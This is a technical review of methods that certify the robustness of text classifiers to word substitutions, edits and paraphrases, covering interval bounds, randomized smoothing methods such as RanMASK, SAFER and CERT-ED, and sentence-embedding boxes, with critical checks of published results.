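If q and k both range from 0 to 2, the plane is 2q. At q = 2 and k = 0 it gives 4, although the product is 0. A second valid plane, 2k, is exact at that point but gives 4 at q = 0 and k = 2, where the product is also 0. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two as (1 − α) · 2q + α · 2k. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can search for the values of α that certify the largest region.

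Liu and colleagues compared this search with Shi and colleagues' method on ten sentiment classifiers. With one layer, the two performed about the same. With six layers, the search certified distances up to 3.6 times larger, and with TinyBERT, a four-layer relative of BERT, up to 2.7 times larger. The gain grew with depth because deeper networks had more loose bounds to tighten.

Those distances define a ball around the embedding of a single word, with the other words held fixed. As in adversarial training, the ball can contain words of opposite meaning, and it does not cover texts in which two words have changed. The results therefore do not show how many reviews would keep their label under every combination of substitutions from a set of synonym lists.

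Softmax, the next operation in an attention head, turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. Bounding each weight separately loses this property. If two words' scores can each range from −1 to 1, each weight can be as high as 0.88, so the two upper bounds add up to 1.76. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter bounds for this step. These bounds also improved results for a transformer that classifies film reviews.

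DeepT, a verifier by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), uses zonotopes, which describe every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the three-word example,

t = 4 + 0.5e₁ + e₂ + 0.5e₃

with one unknown for each word. The hidden units reuse these unknowns, so part of the uncertainty cancels when the network subtracts h₂ from h₁. The bend in ReLU requires a fourth unknown, giving h₂ = 0.75(t − 3) + 0.375 + 0.375e₄, and the lowest possible score is again 1. In a large network the unknowns pile up. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) credits DeepT with improving speed and precision by reducing their number and by requiring the softmax weights to add up to 1.

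Synonym lists can be easier to handle exactly than the boxes that replace them. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves this for a single attention head. Consider one number that the head outputs. It is a weighted average of values v_j, one for each word, with weights proportional to exp(s_j), where s_j is the word's score. The average can exceed a threshold λ only if

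the sum over words of exp(s_j) · (v_j − λ) can exceed 0

When the word supplying the query is fixed, each term depends on only one word. The program can therefore choose the worst substitute for each word separately, then adjust λ until the largest possible sum is zero. If the query word also has substitutes, the program repeats the calculation for each of them. For 100 words with five options each, this means computing about 2,500 scores instead of checking 5¹⁰⁰ texts.

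Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even for two words when boxes replace the lists, so no efficient general method is known or expected. But Ataei's result for lists does not extend directly to a whole transformer. After the first attention layer, the vector at each position depends on many words, so a program can no longer choose each word's substitute separately.

Ataei also tested a new bound on the heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. The bound was typically 4 to 20 times tighter than the one from CROWN, a standard linear-relaxation method. CROWN bounds operations one at a time, so it adds up worst cases that cannot all occur together, much as the intervals did with h₁ and h₂. Ataei's bounds are for individual heads, and the whole classifiers that Liu and colleagues verified had at most six layers, so neither study comes close to certifying a current large language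 model over synonym lists.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

Instead of following intervals through the network, growth-bound methods limit the slope of its output. Let F_i be the network's i-th output and x_j its j-th input. A growth bound matrix M has entries M_ij at least as large as the slope of F_i with respect to x_j, ignoring its sign, at every permitted input. If the inputs move by δ, then

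|F_i(x + δ) − F_i(x)| ≤ sum over j of M_ij · |δ_j|

In the three-word example with the hidden layer, the steepest slope is 1 for every word, and each substitution moves a word's value by at most 1, so three substitutions lower the score by at most 3. "Really good film" scores 2, which gives a guaranteed minimum of 2 − 3 = −1. This is better than the −2 from intervals but still too low for a certificate. The bound is loose because it uses the steepest slope everywhere, even though the score is flat once t exceeds 3.

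Bouri and Saoud derived such matrices for convolutional networks, LSTM recurrent networks, and S4, which processes a sentence through a repeated linear update. They added the sum of each matrix's entries to the training loss to make the network less sensitive. Training the LSTM this way took 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

They report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but the same figure appears in their results as accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches for harmful combinations of substitutes. It is therefore a score against one attack, not the share of reviews with a proof of robustness. Under PWWS, the WordNet-based attack, their convolutional network scored 76.3% and their LSTM 76.8%.

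The proof also does not cover the whole LSTM. Bouri and Saoud calculate the matrix only for the last step in each reading direction, so the proof does not bound how much a change early in the review can alter the state that reaches that step. They also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler with BERT, but derive no matrix for BERT's own layers.

*S-GBT* (2026) extends the method to curvature, the rate at which the slopes themselves change, for LSTMs and convolutional networks. It adds a second term to the right-hand side of the inequality:

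½ · sum over j and k of T_ijk · |δ_j| · |δ_k|

where T_ijk limits the curvature. The paper describes the result as tighter, but M already limits the slope at every permitted input, so the original inequality holds without the new term. Adding a term that is never negative can only loosen the bound. A curvature term would help if the first term used the actual slope at x instead of the steepest slope anywhere. Penalising curvature during training may still make a network more robust, but that is a separate claim, which needs its own evidence.

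The main result of *S-GBT* is 90.7% certified robust accuracy on sorting Yahoo questions by topic, 23.4 points above the earlier method. This too is accuracy under PSO, and the test included only texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. The network's accuracy on unaltered texts was 63.3%, so it would still classify about 57% of all texts correctly under the attack. Bouri and Saoud's 67.3% appears to come from a random sample that included misclassified texts. If so, the newer method did worse when both are measured over all texts.

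### The same list for attacker and defender

All these certificates assume that the defender knows which substitutes an attacker will use. Suppose an attacker replaces "good" in the three-word review with "decent", whose embedding is 0.5. The linear scorer gives "truly decent film" a score of 0 + 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5 and marks it negative. The proof is still correct for the original 12 texts, but it doesn't cover this one because "decent" was not on the list.

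Such gaps are common. Of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 had no listed neighbour, so a certificate covers no replacements for them. The share may be lower in reviews, where common words make up most of the text. Their tests under attack used the same lists as their certificates, so the close match between 75.0% and 74.2% does not show how well the model handles substitutes from other sources. *SAFER* (2020), which certifies by sampling altered texts instead of bounding the network, also starts from a synonym table.

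A defender can add more words to the lists, but each addition can enlarge the boxes and make a certificate harder to obtain. It also makes the other assumption, that every listed word is a true synonym, less likely to hold. One substitution in Huang and colleagues' study turned "fails loudly in execution" into "fails aloud in execution", which no longer makes much sense, although the review is still negative. In Jia and colleagues' study, an attack that stayed within the lists turned "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky".

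Filtering the lists for each sentence removes some bad substitutes. But Jia and colleagues' filter tested substitutes one at a time in the original text, while the certificate covers every combination, which may include substitutes that are acceptable separately but not together. The calculation uses only the embeddings of the listed words, so it can succeed even if some of the resulting texts no longer have the original's true label.

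## Certificates from voting over randomly altered copies

Interval bounds and their relatives need access to a network's weights, and they get looser as the network gets deeper. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the labels that a classifier outputs. It wraps an existing classifier f in a vote:

1. Make many copies of the text x and alter each one at random, for example by hiding most of its words.
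2. Run f on every copy.
3. Return the label with the most votes.

Let p_c(x) be the probability that f gives the label c to a random copy of x. The wrapped classifier g returns the label with the largest p_c(x), and the certificate applies to g, not to f. If someone changes a few words of x, many copies have those words blanked out and stay the same, which limits how much the vote can shift. When the winning label's lead is too large for that shift to overturn, no permitted change can alter g's answer. The argument works for a network of any size, including BERT. Developers usually train f on altered copies too, because an ordinary classifier performs poorly on text that is mostly blanks.

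### How masking limits the shift

Suppose a text has n words, each copy leaves k randomly chosen words visible and masks the rest, and an attacker replaces r words. A copy shows none of the replaced words with probability

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

Such a copy is identical whether it came from the original text or the altered one, so f must give it the same label. Only the other copies can change their votes, and their share is

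Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

In the worst case, all of them voted for the winning label c before the change and vote against it afterwards. The altered text x′ therefore satisfies

p_c(x′) ≥ p_c(x) − Δ

and c keeps its majority as long as p_c(x) − Δ > 0.5.

If each copy of a 20-word text leaves four words visible, there are 4,845 possible copies. If the attacker changes two words, 3,060 of the copies, or 63%, show neither. The votes from the other 37% might all change, so c needs more than about 87% of the original vote to be sure of keeping its majority. If the attacker changes three words, only 2,380 copies, or 49%, are unaffected, so even a unanimous vote could lose its majority and the bound can't certify any prediction.

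Hiding more words raises the limit. With one visible word, a copy avoids the changed words with probability (n − r)/n, so a 20-word text could in principle be certified against nine changed words, but only if f labels the text correctly from a single word more than 95% of the time. With ten changed words the bound fails again, because half of the copies show a changed word. A larger k increases that share, so no choice of k can certify a text against changes to half its words.

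With more than two labels, c can win with less than half the vote. A certificate can then require that c's lead over the runner-up exceeds 2Δ, which is easier to satisfy when the opposing votes are split. But the lead is at most 1, so Δ must still be below one half.

Paraphrases often change that many words. The two headlines about Turkey and the EU differ in four of their eight positions, which is more than the certificate covers. Hamming distance also compares texts position by position, so moving one word can count as changing many. "Yesterday I saw the film" and "I saw the film yesterday" contain the same five words but differ in all five positions.

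### RanMASK and its extra factor

Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, turned this argument into RanMASK, a defence for text classifiers. Levine and Feizi had earlier used the same idea for images, hiding pixels instead of words. The bound holds whatever replacements the attacker chooses, so the defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's synonym list. A misspelling such as "fo0tba1l" counts as one changed word.

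The tests used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. On AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, RanMASK certified more than half of the test texts against any change to five words. It hid 90% of each text and still classified 91.1% of unaltered articles correctly. On SST-2, a collection of short film reviews, it certified more than half of the texts against any change to two words. Accuracy was 83.3% with 70% of the words hidden and 81.4% with 80% hidden, compared with 92.4% with only 20% or 30% hidden. With 90% hidden, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing between two labels.

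The difference probably comes from how widely the evidence for a label is spread through the text. A news article has words about its topic throughout, so a few visible words are often enough to identify it. The sentiment of a short review may depend on one or two words, and most copies hide them.

Five words is close to the most this method could certify on AG News. The articles average 43 words, according to Zeng and colleagues, so hiding 90% leaves about four visible. If six words are changed, 54% of the copies show none of them. If seven are changed, 48% do, which is too few for a certificate.

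RanMASK also adjusts the basic bound. A copy that already voted against c can't be lost to the attacker, so the vote for c falls by at most βΔ instead of Δ. Here β is the share of votes that c received on the original text among copies showing at least one of the changed positions. This is a valid refinement, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. In their algorithm, Zeng and colleagues set β equal to the overall vote share for c, which turns the condition into p_c(x) · (1 − Δ) > 0.5. For 20 words with four visible, the two versions compare as follows:

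| Changed words | Copies showing none of them | Vote needed, basic bound | Vote needed, RanMASK's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 63% | 87% | 79% |
| 3 | 49% | Impossible | Impossible |

The factor makes a certificate for two changed words easier to obtain, but a certificate for three is still impossible. Even the exact β would not help with three, because only copies that show no changed word have guaranteed votes, and they are a minority.

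Setting β to the overall vote share can also certify a text that is not safe. Suppose f votes positive on every copy that shows "superb" or "delightful", and on 68% of the copies that show neither. The total is about 80%, so RanMASK's version certifies the review against any two changes. But an attacker could replace those two words and make f vote for another label on every copy that shows a replacement. Only 43% of the votes would then still be positive, and the review could lose its label.

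Zeng and colleagues checked their approximation by averaging β over 200 random choices of positions, and found it very close to the overall vote share. An attacker does not choose positions at random, so this average does not guarantee anything about the worst case. The medians of five and two words therefore depend on an approximation, although the basic bound might still support many of the certificates.

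### Every word at once, from a synonym table

*SAFER* limits the attacker to substitutes from a synonym table but allows every word in the text to change at once. To make its copies, it replaces each word with one drawn at random from a set of up to 100 related words, rather than blanking words out. A copy of "An old story for young girls" might read "An aged tale for boyish ladies".

The certificate depends on how much these sets overlap. If an attacker swaps "old" for "aged", the copies draw from the set for "aged" instead of the set for "old", and the swap makes a difference only where the two sets differ. Let q_i be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its listed synonyms, as a share of the set's size. The vote for any label then changes by at most

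1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_n

and the certificate holds if the winner leads the runner-up by more than twice this amount. For a 20-word text with overlaps of 99%, the vote can change by 18 percentage points, so the winner needs a lead of more than 36 points. With overlaps of 95% the vote can change by 64 points, and no lead is large enough. A film review of 200 words needs overlaps that are almost complete.

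SAFER builds each word's replacement set by following chains of synonyms. If a word belongs to a chain-linked group of at most 100 words, every member of the group has the same replacement set, so swapping one member for another has no effect on the vote. This is close to treating all linked words as identical, an idea Jia and colleagues considered, and it has a similar drawback because the voting classifier cannot tell the members of such a group apart.

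The limit on set size controls this trade-off. The figures below are for a small convolutional network on IMDB film reviews:

| Largest replacement set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 words | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT, SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.35%. An undefended BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. In the same comparison, the two interval methods from 2019 reached 79.7% and 78.7% with smaller networks. On Amazon product reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% and 12.4% for the interval methods.

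The IMDB result covers a very large number of word combinations on a network that interval bounds could not handle. But like the interval certificates, it no longer applies if even one substitute comes from outside the table. The 87.35% figure and RanMASK's five-word result can't be ranked against each other because neither perturbation set contains the other.

### Insertions, deletions and moved words

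Neither method covers an added word. CERT-ED, by Huang and colleagues, handles this by deleting words instead of masking them. To make each copy, it drops each word independently with probability p and closes the gaps. If someone inserts "really" into "The film is good", any copy that drops "really" could also have come from the original. Masking "really" would leave an extra blank, making the copy one word too long to have come from the original.

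Let m be the winning label's lead over the runner-up, as a share of the vote. The certificate covers r edits if

p^r ≥ 1 − m/2

The left-hand side is the probability that a copy drops all r substituted words. The votes from the remaining copies may switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the lead can shrink by up to twice their share. Huang and colleagues prove that r substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius holds for any mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions. If the vote is unanimous, the certificate covers up to three edits at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%.

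Their results show how much depends on the task:

| Data and average length | Deletion rate | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Median number of edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 38 words | 80% | 93.3% | 2 |
| AG News, 38 words | 90% | 91.7% | 3 |
| IMDB reviews, 231 words | 90% | 88.3% | 2 |
| IMDB reviews, 231 words | 99% | 68.0% | 6 |
| Spam filtering, 228 words | 90% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Spam filtering, 228 words | 99% | 84.2% | 25 |
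| Satirical news, 385 words | 95% | 92.1% | 8 |
| Satirical news, 385 words | 99% | 85.8% | 16 |

The spam filter was still right about 84% of the time after 99% of each message was removed, leaving two or three words on average. With the same share removed, accuracy on film reviews, which are about as long, fell to 68%.

At the same deletion or masking rate, CERT-ED and RanMASK usually had similar median radii, but a given number of edits covers more than the same number of substitutions. Moving "yesterday" to the other end of the sentence takes two edits, one deletion and one insertion, compared with five substitutions. Huang and colleagues also counted the texts in each certified set, and on satirical news CERT-ED's sets were up to 10¹⁰ times larger than RanMASK's at the same certified accuracy. The size of these sets is a poor measure of how well they cover real rewrites, because they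 include every string of words within a few edits of the original, and nearly all of these are texts nobody would write. Someone who rewords a 385-word article will normally make far more than eight or even 16 edits.

Deleting words does not get around the limit at half the text either. Suppose the attacker makes n/2 edits, and write s for p^(n/2). A copy comes out completely empty with probability pⁿ, which is s². All empty copies get the same label from f. If this is not the winning label, the winner's lead is at most 1 − 2s², and the condition for a certificate becomes

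s ≥ ½ + s²

No value of s satisfies this, because s − s² is never more than ¼. So only texts with the label f gives to an empty page could have such a certificate.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, approached insertions and deletions differently. They pad every text to a fixed length and describe each change as a combination of moving words and altering embeddings. This produces four certificates, whose radii have different units:

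| Change | How the method alters the copies | What the radius measures |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Swaps words, favouring the closest synonyms | Sum of the synonyms' ranks |
| Reordering | Shuffles words within groups | Total number of places that words move |
| Insertion | Shuffles the text and adds noise to the embeddings | Places moved, and distance between embeddings |
| Deletion | Shuffles the text and blanks out words | Places moved, and number of words deleted |

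A substitution radius of 200, for example, allows each word in a 50-word text to change to any of its four closest synonyms.

With BERT on IMDB, the best certified accuracies were 89.6% for substitution, 92.4% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion, all close to the 91.5% that an undefended BERT scored on unaltered reviews. But Zhang and colleagues report these percentages without a radius, and their curves show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows, then dropping abruptly to zero. The high figures for reordering partly reflect how little these classifiers depend on word order, since certified accuracy was still 91.8% when the entire review was shuffled in each copy.

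The insertion certificate covers an inserted word only if its embedding is close enough to that of the word it displaces. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, with BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five nearest words, and 11% of those drawn from the 50 nearest.

Huang and colleagues found a more basic gap in Text-CRS. If a text of n words fills the whole input, deleting its first word moves the other n − 1 words forward one place each and sends a blank n − 1 places to the end, for a total of 2(n − 1) places. Text-CRS can certify a total of at most n, even with a unanimous vote, so it cannot cover this deletion in any text longer than two words. Insertions have the same problem. Deleting a word near the end moves fewer words and may be covered, but a radius measured by edit distance has to allow an edit anywhere, so the certified radius is zero.

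Zhang and colleagues also tested CISS, a method that combines interval bounds with random noise. CISS maps the text into a vector space and adds the noise there, so its radius is a distance in that space and does not convert into a number of words. On IMDB with BERT, it certified between 82.4% and 84.8% of reviews, depending on the noise level. Zhang and colleagues write that Text-CRS was more accurate in every setting, but in their own figures CISS was ahead at the highest noise level, 84.0% to 78.8%.

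### Voting with large language models

Voting requires only the classifier's labels, so it also works with a language model that users access through a paid interface. *CluCERT*, published in December 2025, does this with ChatGPT-3.5, which is far behind current models. A language model first shortens the text to a fixed number of its most important words. The method then makes 1,000 copies with some of these words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by embedding similarity, and counts only the votes from the largest group.

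CluCERT's average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News, compared with 1.24 and 2.78 for RanMASK on the same shortened texts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, CluCERT averaged 1.16 and RanMASK 0.80. The grouping step accounted for only a small part of the gain, since without it CluCERT averaged 1.51 on SST-2 and 3.38 on AG News.

These radii count changes to the shortened text, not to the user's original text. Changing one word of the original may lead the language model to keep different words, so the shortened text may differ in several places. A certificate that covers three word changes in the shortened text therefore does not guarantee that the prediction will stay the same after even one change to the original.

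The proof also has a gap. Like the proof for masking, it relies on the original and the altered text producing identical copies whenever the changed words are hidden. But CluCERT fills the hidden positions with synonyms of the hidden words, so if an attacker changes "good" to "polite", the copies may contain synonyms of "polite" instead of synonyms of "good". The theorem about grouping does not close this gap, because it assumes that grouping raises the winner's share of the vote. The published radii are therefore better read as estimates of stability than as guarantees.

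CluCERT's radius is still a Hamming distance, although the method uses meaning to choose its copies. The radius of a 2026 method called "certified semantic smoothing" also counts changed word pieces. Choosing copies that keep the meaning can make the vote more stable, but it doesn't bring a paraphrase with many changed words inside the radius.

### Sampling error and cost

The probabilities in all these bounds refer to every possible copy of a text, which is far too many to classify. The methods instead classify a random sample of copies and calculate a lower confidence limit for the winner's share of the vote. RanMASK uses 5,000 copies and a confidence level of 95%. If 4,400 of them (88%) vote for the winner, the lower limit is about 87.2%, just enough to certify the 20-word example against two changed words. With 88 votes out of 100, the limit would be about 81%, too low for the basic bound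 to certify the same text against two changed words.

A confidence level of 95% means that the procedure may overstate the winner's share for up to one text in 20. Most of these errors would be harmless, because the vote is rarely close enough to the threshold for a small overstatement to matter. Still, a 5% error rate is a much weaker guarantee than the usual 0.01%. CERT-ED and CluCERT also use 95%. Text-CRS uses 99.9% and draws 100,000 copies per text, so certifying its 500 test texts takes 50 million runs of the classifier for each setting.

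The time per text depends on the length of the copies. On a data-centre graphics processor, CERT-ED took 2.4 seconds to classify and certify an average AG News article and 5.8 seconds for an average satirical article. RanMASK took longer, at 4.0 and 17.8 seconds, because its masked copies are as long as the original, while CERT-ED's deletions make its copies much shorter.

Every prediction made after a text is certified also takes computation, because it requires another vote. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, and a vote over a small sample can have a different result. If the right label still gets 51% of the vote over all copies of an altered text, the certificate is correct, but that label would lose a vote among 100 copies almost 40% of the time. RanMASK and CERT-ED both used 100 copies per prediction in tests against attacks.

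Zeng and colleagues point out another weakness in those attack tests. TextFooler and similar attacks rely on confidence scores to guide their edits, but a voting classifier often gives nearly all its votes to one label, so small edits leave the count unchanged and the attack gets no guidance. On AG News with BERT, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% when it output a count of votes, but 26.1% when it output the average of the copies' raw scores.

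RanMASK showed the same pattern with only 5% of the words masked, scoring 68.6% with votes and 13.2% with averaged scores. At that masking rate, it can certify predictions against almost no word changes. The method resembles the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. A valid certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, but a high score under TextFooler may show only that voting hid the signal TextFooler uses.

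## Certificates over regions of sentence-embedding space

Certificates over synonym lists, masked words or edits all measure change word by word, so they usually don't cover a paraphrase that replaces most of a sentence. Another way to define a perturbation set is to use a sentence encoder, a network trained to turn each sentence into a single vector, with similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings. If the encoder works well, the vectors for "I enjoyed this movie" and "The film is good" are close together.

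Casadio and colleagues certify classifiers over regions around such vectors. They use the two data sets described earlier, one of questions asking a chatbot whether it is human and one of medical queries. They certify only the class that the chatbot must not miss, which they call positive. The method has five steps:

1. **Rewrite.** Take a positive training sentence and generate several rewrites of it, by editing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase it.
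2. **Embed.** Use the encoder E to turn the sentence and its rewrites into vectors of 30 numbers. The smallest encoder they tried, a version of Sentence-BERT, has 22 million parameters.
3. **Enclose.** Record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These limits define a box S that contains all the vectors.
4. **Train.** Train a small network N, with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, to label the vectors.
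5. **Prove.** Use a verifier to try to show that N(z) is positive for every point z in S.

The word-level boxes described earlier enclose the synonyms for each position in a text. In sentence-embedding space, a single box encloses whole sentences, which can differ in length and word order.

The convex hull of the vectors would fit them more closely than a box, but the time to compute it grows roughly as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For 17 points in 30 dimensions, that is 17¹⁵, or about 3 × 10¹⁸. Casadio and colleagues rotate the box's axes instead. Suppose a sentence and two rewrites have the vectors (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The ordinary box around them is a square that includes the corners (1, 3) and (3, 1), which are far from all three sentences. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees shrinks the box to the line segment from (1, 1) to (3, 3). For real embeddings, Casadio and colleagues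 use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, then align the axes with those directions.

*ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the software for this work, a Python library that prepares text data and networks for existing verifiers.

### The embedding gap and three ways to measure it

An encoder turns any sentence into a vector, but it cannot turn an arbitrary vector back into a sentence. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, and nobody can list the sentences whose vectors fall inside it. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap, a term they also use for the encoder's own mistakes, such as placing sentences with different meanings close together.

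One of the robot questions is "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" Vicuna, the language model that wrote many of the rewrites, rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If a box contains the embeddings of both sentences, and the verifier proves that the network labels every point in the box as a robot question, then the network will mislabel the second sentence.

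To report such effects, Casadio and colleagues use three measures. Let S₁ to S_l be the regions, V the vectors of new rewrites of positive sentences, and W the vectors of rewrites from the other class. Then

verifiability = (number of regions for which the proof succeeds) / l

generalisability = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|

embedding error = (number of regions that contain at least one vector from W) / l

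Suppose there are four boxes. If the verifier succeeds on three of them, verifiability is 75%. If 50 of 200 new rewrites land in at least one box, generalisability is 25%. If one box also contains a sentence of the other class, embedding error is 25%.

Earlier work usually reported only verifiability, which gives no indication of coverage.

### Small regions are easy to verify but nearly empty

The simplest region is a cube in which each coordinate of a sentence's vector can move by at most ε. Casadio and colleagues compared cubes of two sizes with boxes built from rewrites, using a network with no robustness training and two verifiers, ERAN and Marabou. ERAN relies on linear relaxation, so it either finds a proof or gives no answer. Given enough time, Marabou can either prove that a region is safe or find a point in it that the network misclassifies.

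| Regions | Data | ERAN proves | Marabou proves | New rewrites inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | Robot | 88.7% | not reported | 1.95% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | Medical | 97.9% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Robot | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Medical | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes built on word edits | Robot | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Boxes built on Polyjuice rewrites | Medical | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

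ERAN verified 97.9% of the small medical cubes, but together the cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 new rewrites, so the certificates covered little beyond the original sentences. Reporting only the percentage verified would make this look like an excellent result.

Cubes ten times wider contained far more rewrites, but ERAN could verify hardly any of these cubes. In 30 dimensions, ten times the width means 10³⁰ times the volume, and a single misclassified point anywhere in a cube prevents a proof. For each data set, a single box around nearly the whole positive class contained 50.9% of the robot rewrites and 37.1% of the medical ones, but ERAN could not verify either box.

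Boxes built on rewrites improved both measures. On the medical data, their average volume was about 200 times that of the wider cubes, yet both verifiers succeeded on more of them. A box can be long in the directions where rewrites vary and narrow in the others, so less of its volume is far from any rewrite.

The test favours these boxes somewhat. Some of the new rewrites were made with the same kinds of word edit and the same generator that Casadio and colleagues had used to build the boxes. All of the new rewrites were also based on training sentences that already had their own region. We can therefore infer little from the 47.7% about questions that weren't in the training data.

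Polyjuice is also an odd source of paraphrases, because it generates counterfactuals, which are versions of a sentence altered in ways that can change its meaning. A counterfactual of a medical query may still be a medical query, so the box's label can be correct even if the box doesn't contain paraphrases.

### Training inside the boxes

Casadio and colleagues then retrained the network in two ways. Data augmentation adds the rewrites of positive sentences to the training data. Adversarial training uses projected gradient descent, as described earlier, but searches for the worst point in a box instead of a ball. Because a box can be much wider in one direction than in another, the step size differs by coordinate.

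These are the shares of boxes that Marabou verified:

| Training | Robot, boxes built on word edits | Medical, boxes built on Polyjuice rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation with the same kind of rewrite | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| Adversarial, inside cubes with ε = 0.05 | 41.9% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial, inside the same kind of box | 45.1% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training inside the boxes nearly quadrupled the share of robot boxes that could be verified and raised the share of medical boxes by more than 20 percentage points. In these experiments, it lowered accuracy on test sentences by about one percentage point.

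Augmentation lowered verifiability in both columns, sharply on the medical data. A likely reason is that it trains the network to give the right label at a few separate points, but the network can still give another label between them. Augmenting the robot data with character edits was an exception, although Casadio and colleagues state the finding without one. Marabou then verified 13.9% of the word-edit boxes, compared with 11.7% under ordinary training, and 8.5% of the character-edit boxes, compared with 4.9%.

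They also conclude that knowledge of the rewrites was the key to successful training, but the table supports this less clearly. On the robot data, adversarial training inside plain cubes of similar volume produced most of the gain. On the medical boxes, with ERAN as the verifier, the cube-trained network scored slightly higher than the box-trained one (59.8% against 57.4%). Searching a region of about the right size seems to matter a great deal, while the importance of its exact shape varies from case to case.

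Verifiability can also rise because the network answers "positive" too often. Only positive regions count, so the always-positive model from the first section would score 100%. In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues built boxes from character edits, word edits and Vicuna's rephrasings, and trained a network adversarially inside them. It identified 98.6% of the robot questions in the test set, up from 91.3%. But the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 95.7% to 85.0%, and was only 60.2% with the largest encoder. They accept some false alarms because failing to disclose that a chatbot is a machine may break the law, while an unnecessary disclosure is only inconvenient. Accepting more false alarms would be hard to justify for a classifier of film reviews, where neither error is clearly worse.

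### How many rewrites the verified boxes contain

The generalisability figures in the first table count every region, including those that no verifier could prove safe. If the verified regions contain a proportional share of the rewrites, then for the best-trained networks they contain about 22% of robot rewrites (45.1% of 47.7%) and 24% of medical ones (82.2% of 28.7%).

In the later experiment, Casadio and colleagues first applied the cosine-similarity filter described earlier. This made the boxes smaller and raised verifiability from 15.9% to 21.9% on the robot data and from 70.6% to 73.5% on the medical data. They then counted only verified boxes and reported 21.7% for robot questions and 70.6% for medical queries.

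The medical figure of 70.6%, though, was probably measured on the same rewrites that were used to build the boxes, not on unseen ones. The paper describes the two sets in the same way. By construction, a box contains the rewrites it was built from, so if the sets are the same, the figure mostly restates how many boxes Marabou verified. The arithmetic fits this explanation, since the filter kept 96.2% of the medical rewrites, Marabou verified 73.5% of the boxes, and multiplying the two gives 70.7%.

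Before filtering, Marabou verified 70.6% of the medical boxes with the 22-million-parameter encoder, but only 24.9% with one of 2.7 billion parameters. Casadio and colleagues attribute this difference to the volume of the boxes, which was 10⁵² to 10⁵⁵ times greater with the larger encoders. In 30 dimensions, that means sides about 50 to 70 times as long. Part of the difference may be due to scale, because an encoder that produces longer vectors also produces bigger boxes, even if it arranges the sentences in the same way.

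### Stronger verifiers and the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The choice of verifier affected the results as much as training did. For one network and one set of medical boxes, the shares verified were as follows:

| Verifier | Regions | Share verified |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Boxes | 88.4% |
| Marabou | Boxes | 82.2% |
| ERAN | Boxes | 57.4% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.7% |
| CORA | Boxes | 29.1% |

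CORA almost doubled its result when it used zonotopes, which fit the vectors more closely than boxes do. Marabou and α,β-CROWN do not accept zonotopes as input, so nobody knows how much they would gain from using them.

The two strongest tools can split a problem into cases. In the earlier three-word example, t lies between 2 and 6, the score is ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 3) − 1, and interval bounds gave a lower bound of −2. A verifier can instead split the range at t = 3. Below 3, the second unit is zero and the score is t − 1, which is at least 1. Above 3, the score is t − (t − 3) − 1, which is always 2. The true minimum is therefore 1, and the proof succeeds. A network with 128 hidden units could need up to 2¹²⁸ cases, but the verifier has to split only the units whose sign is uncertain, and it can stop splitting a case once simple bounds decide it.

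In 2024, Casadio and colleagues contributed boxes of this kind to the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, as a benchmark called safeNLP. It has one adversarially trained network for each data set and 1,080 randomly chosen boxes, with a limit of 20 seconds per box. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN decided every box, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN and a newcomer called Vibecheck both decided every box, each with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.

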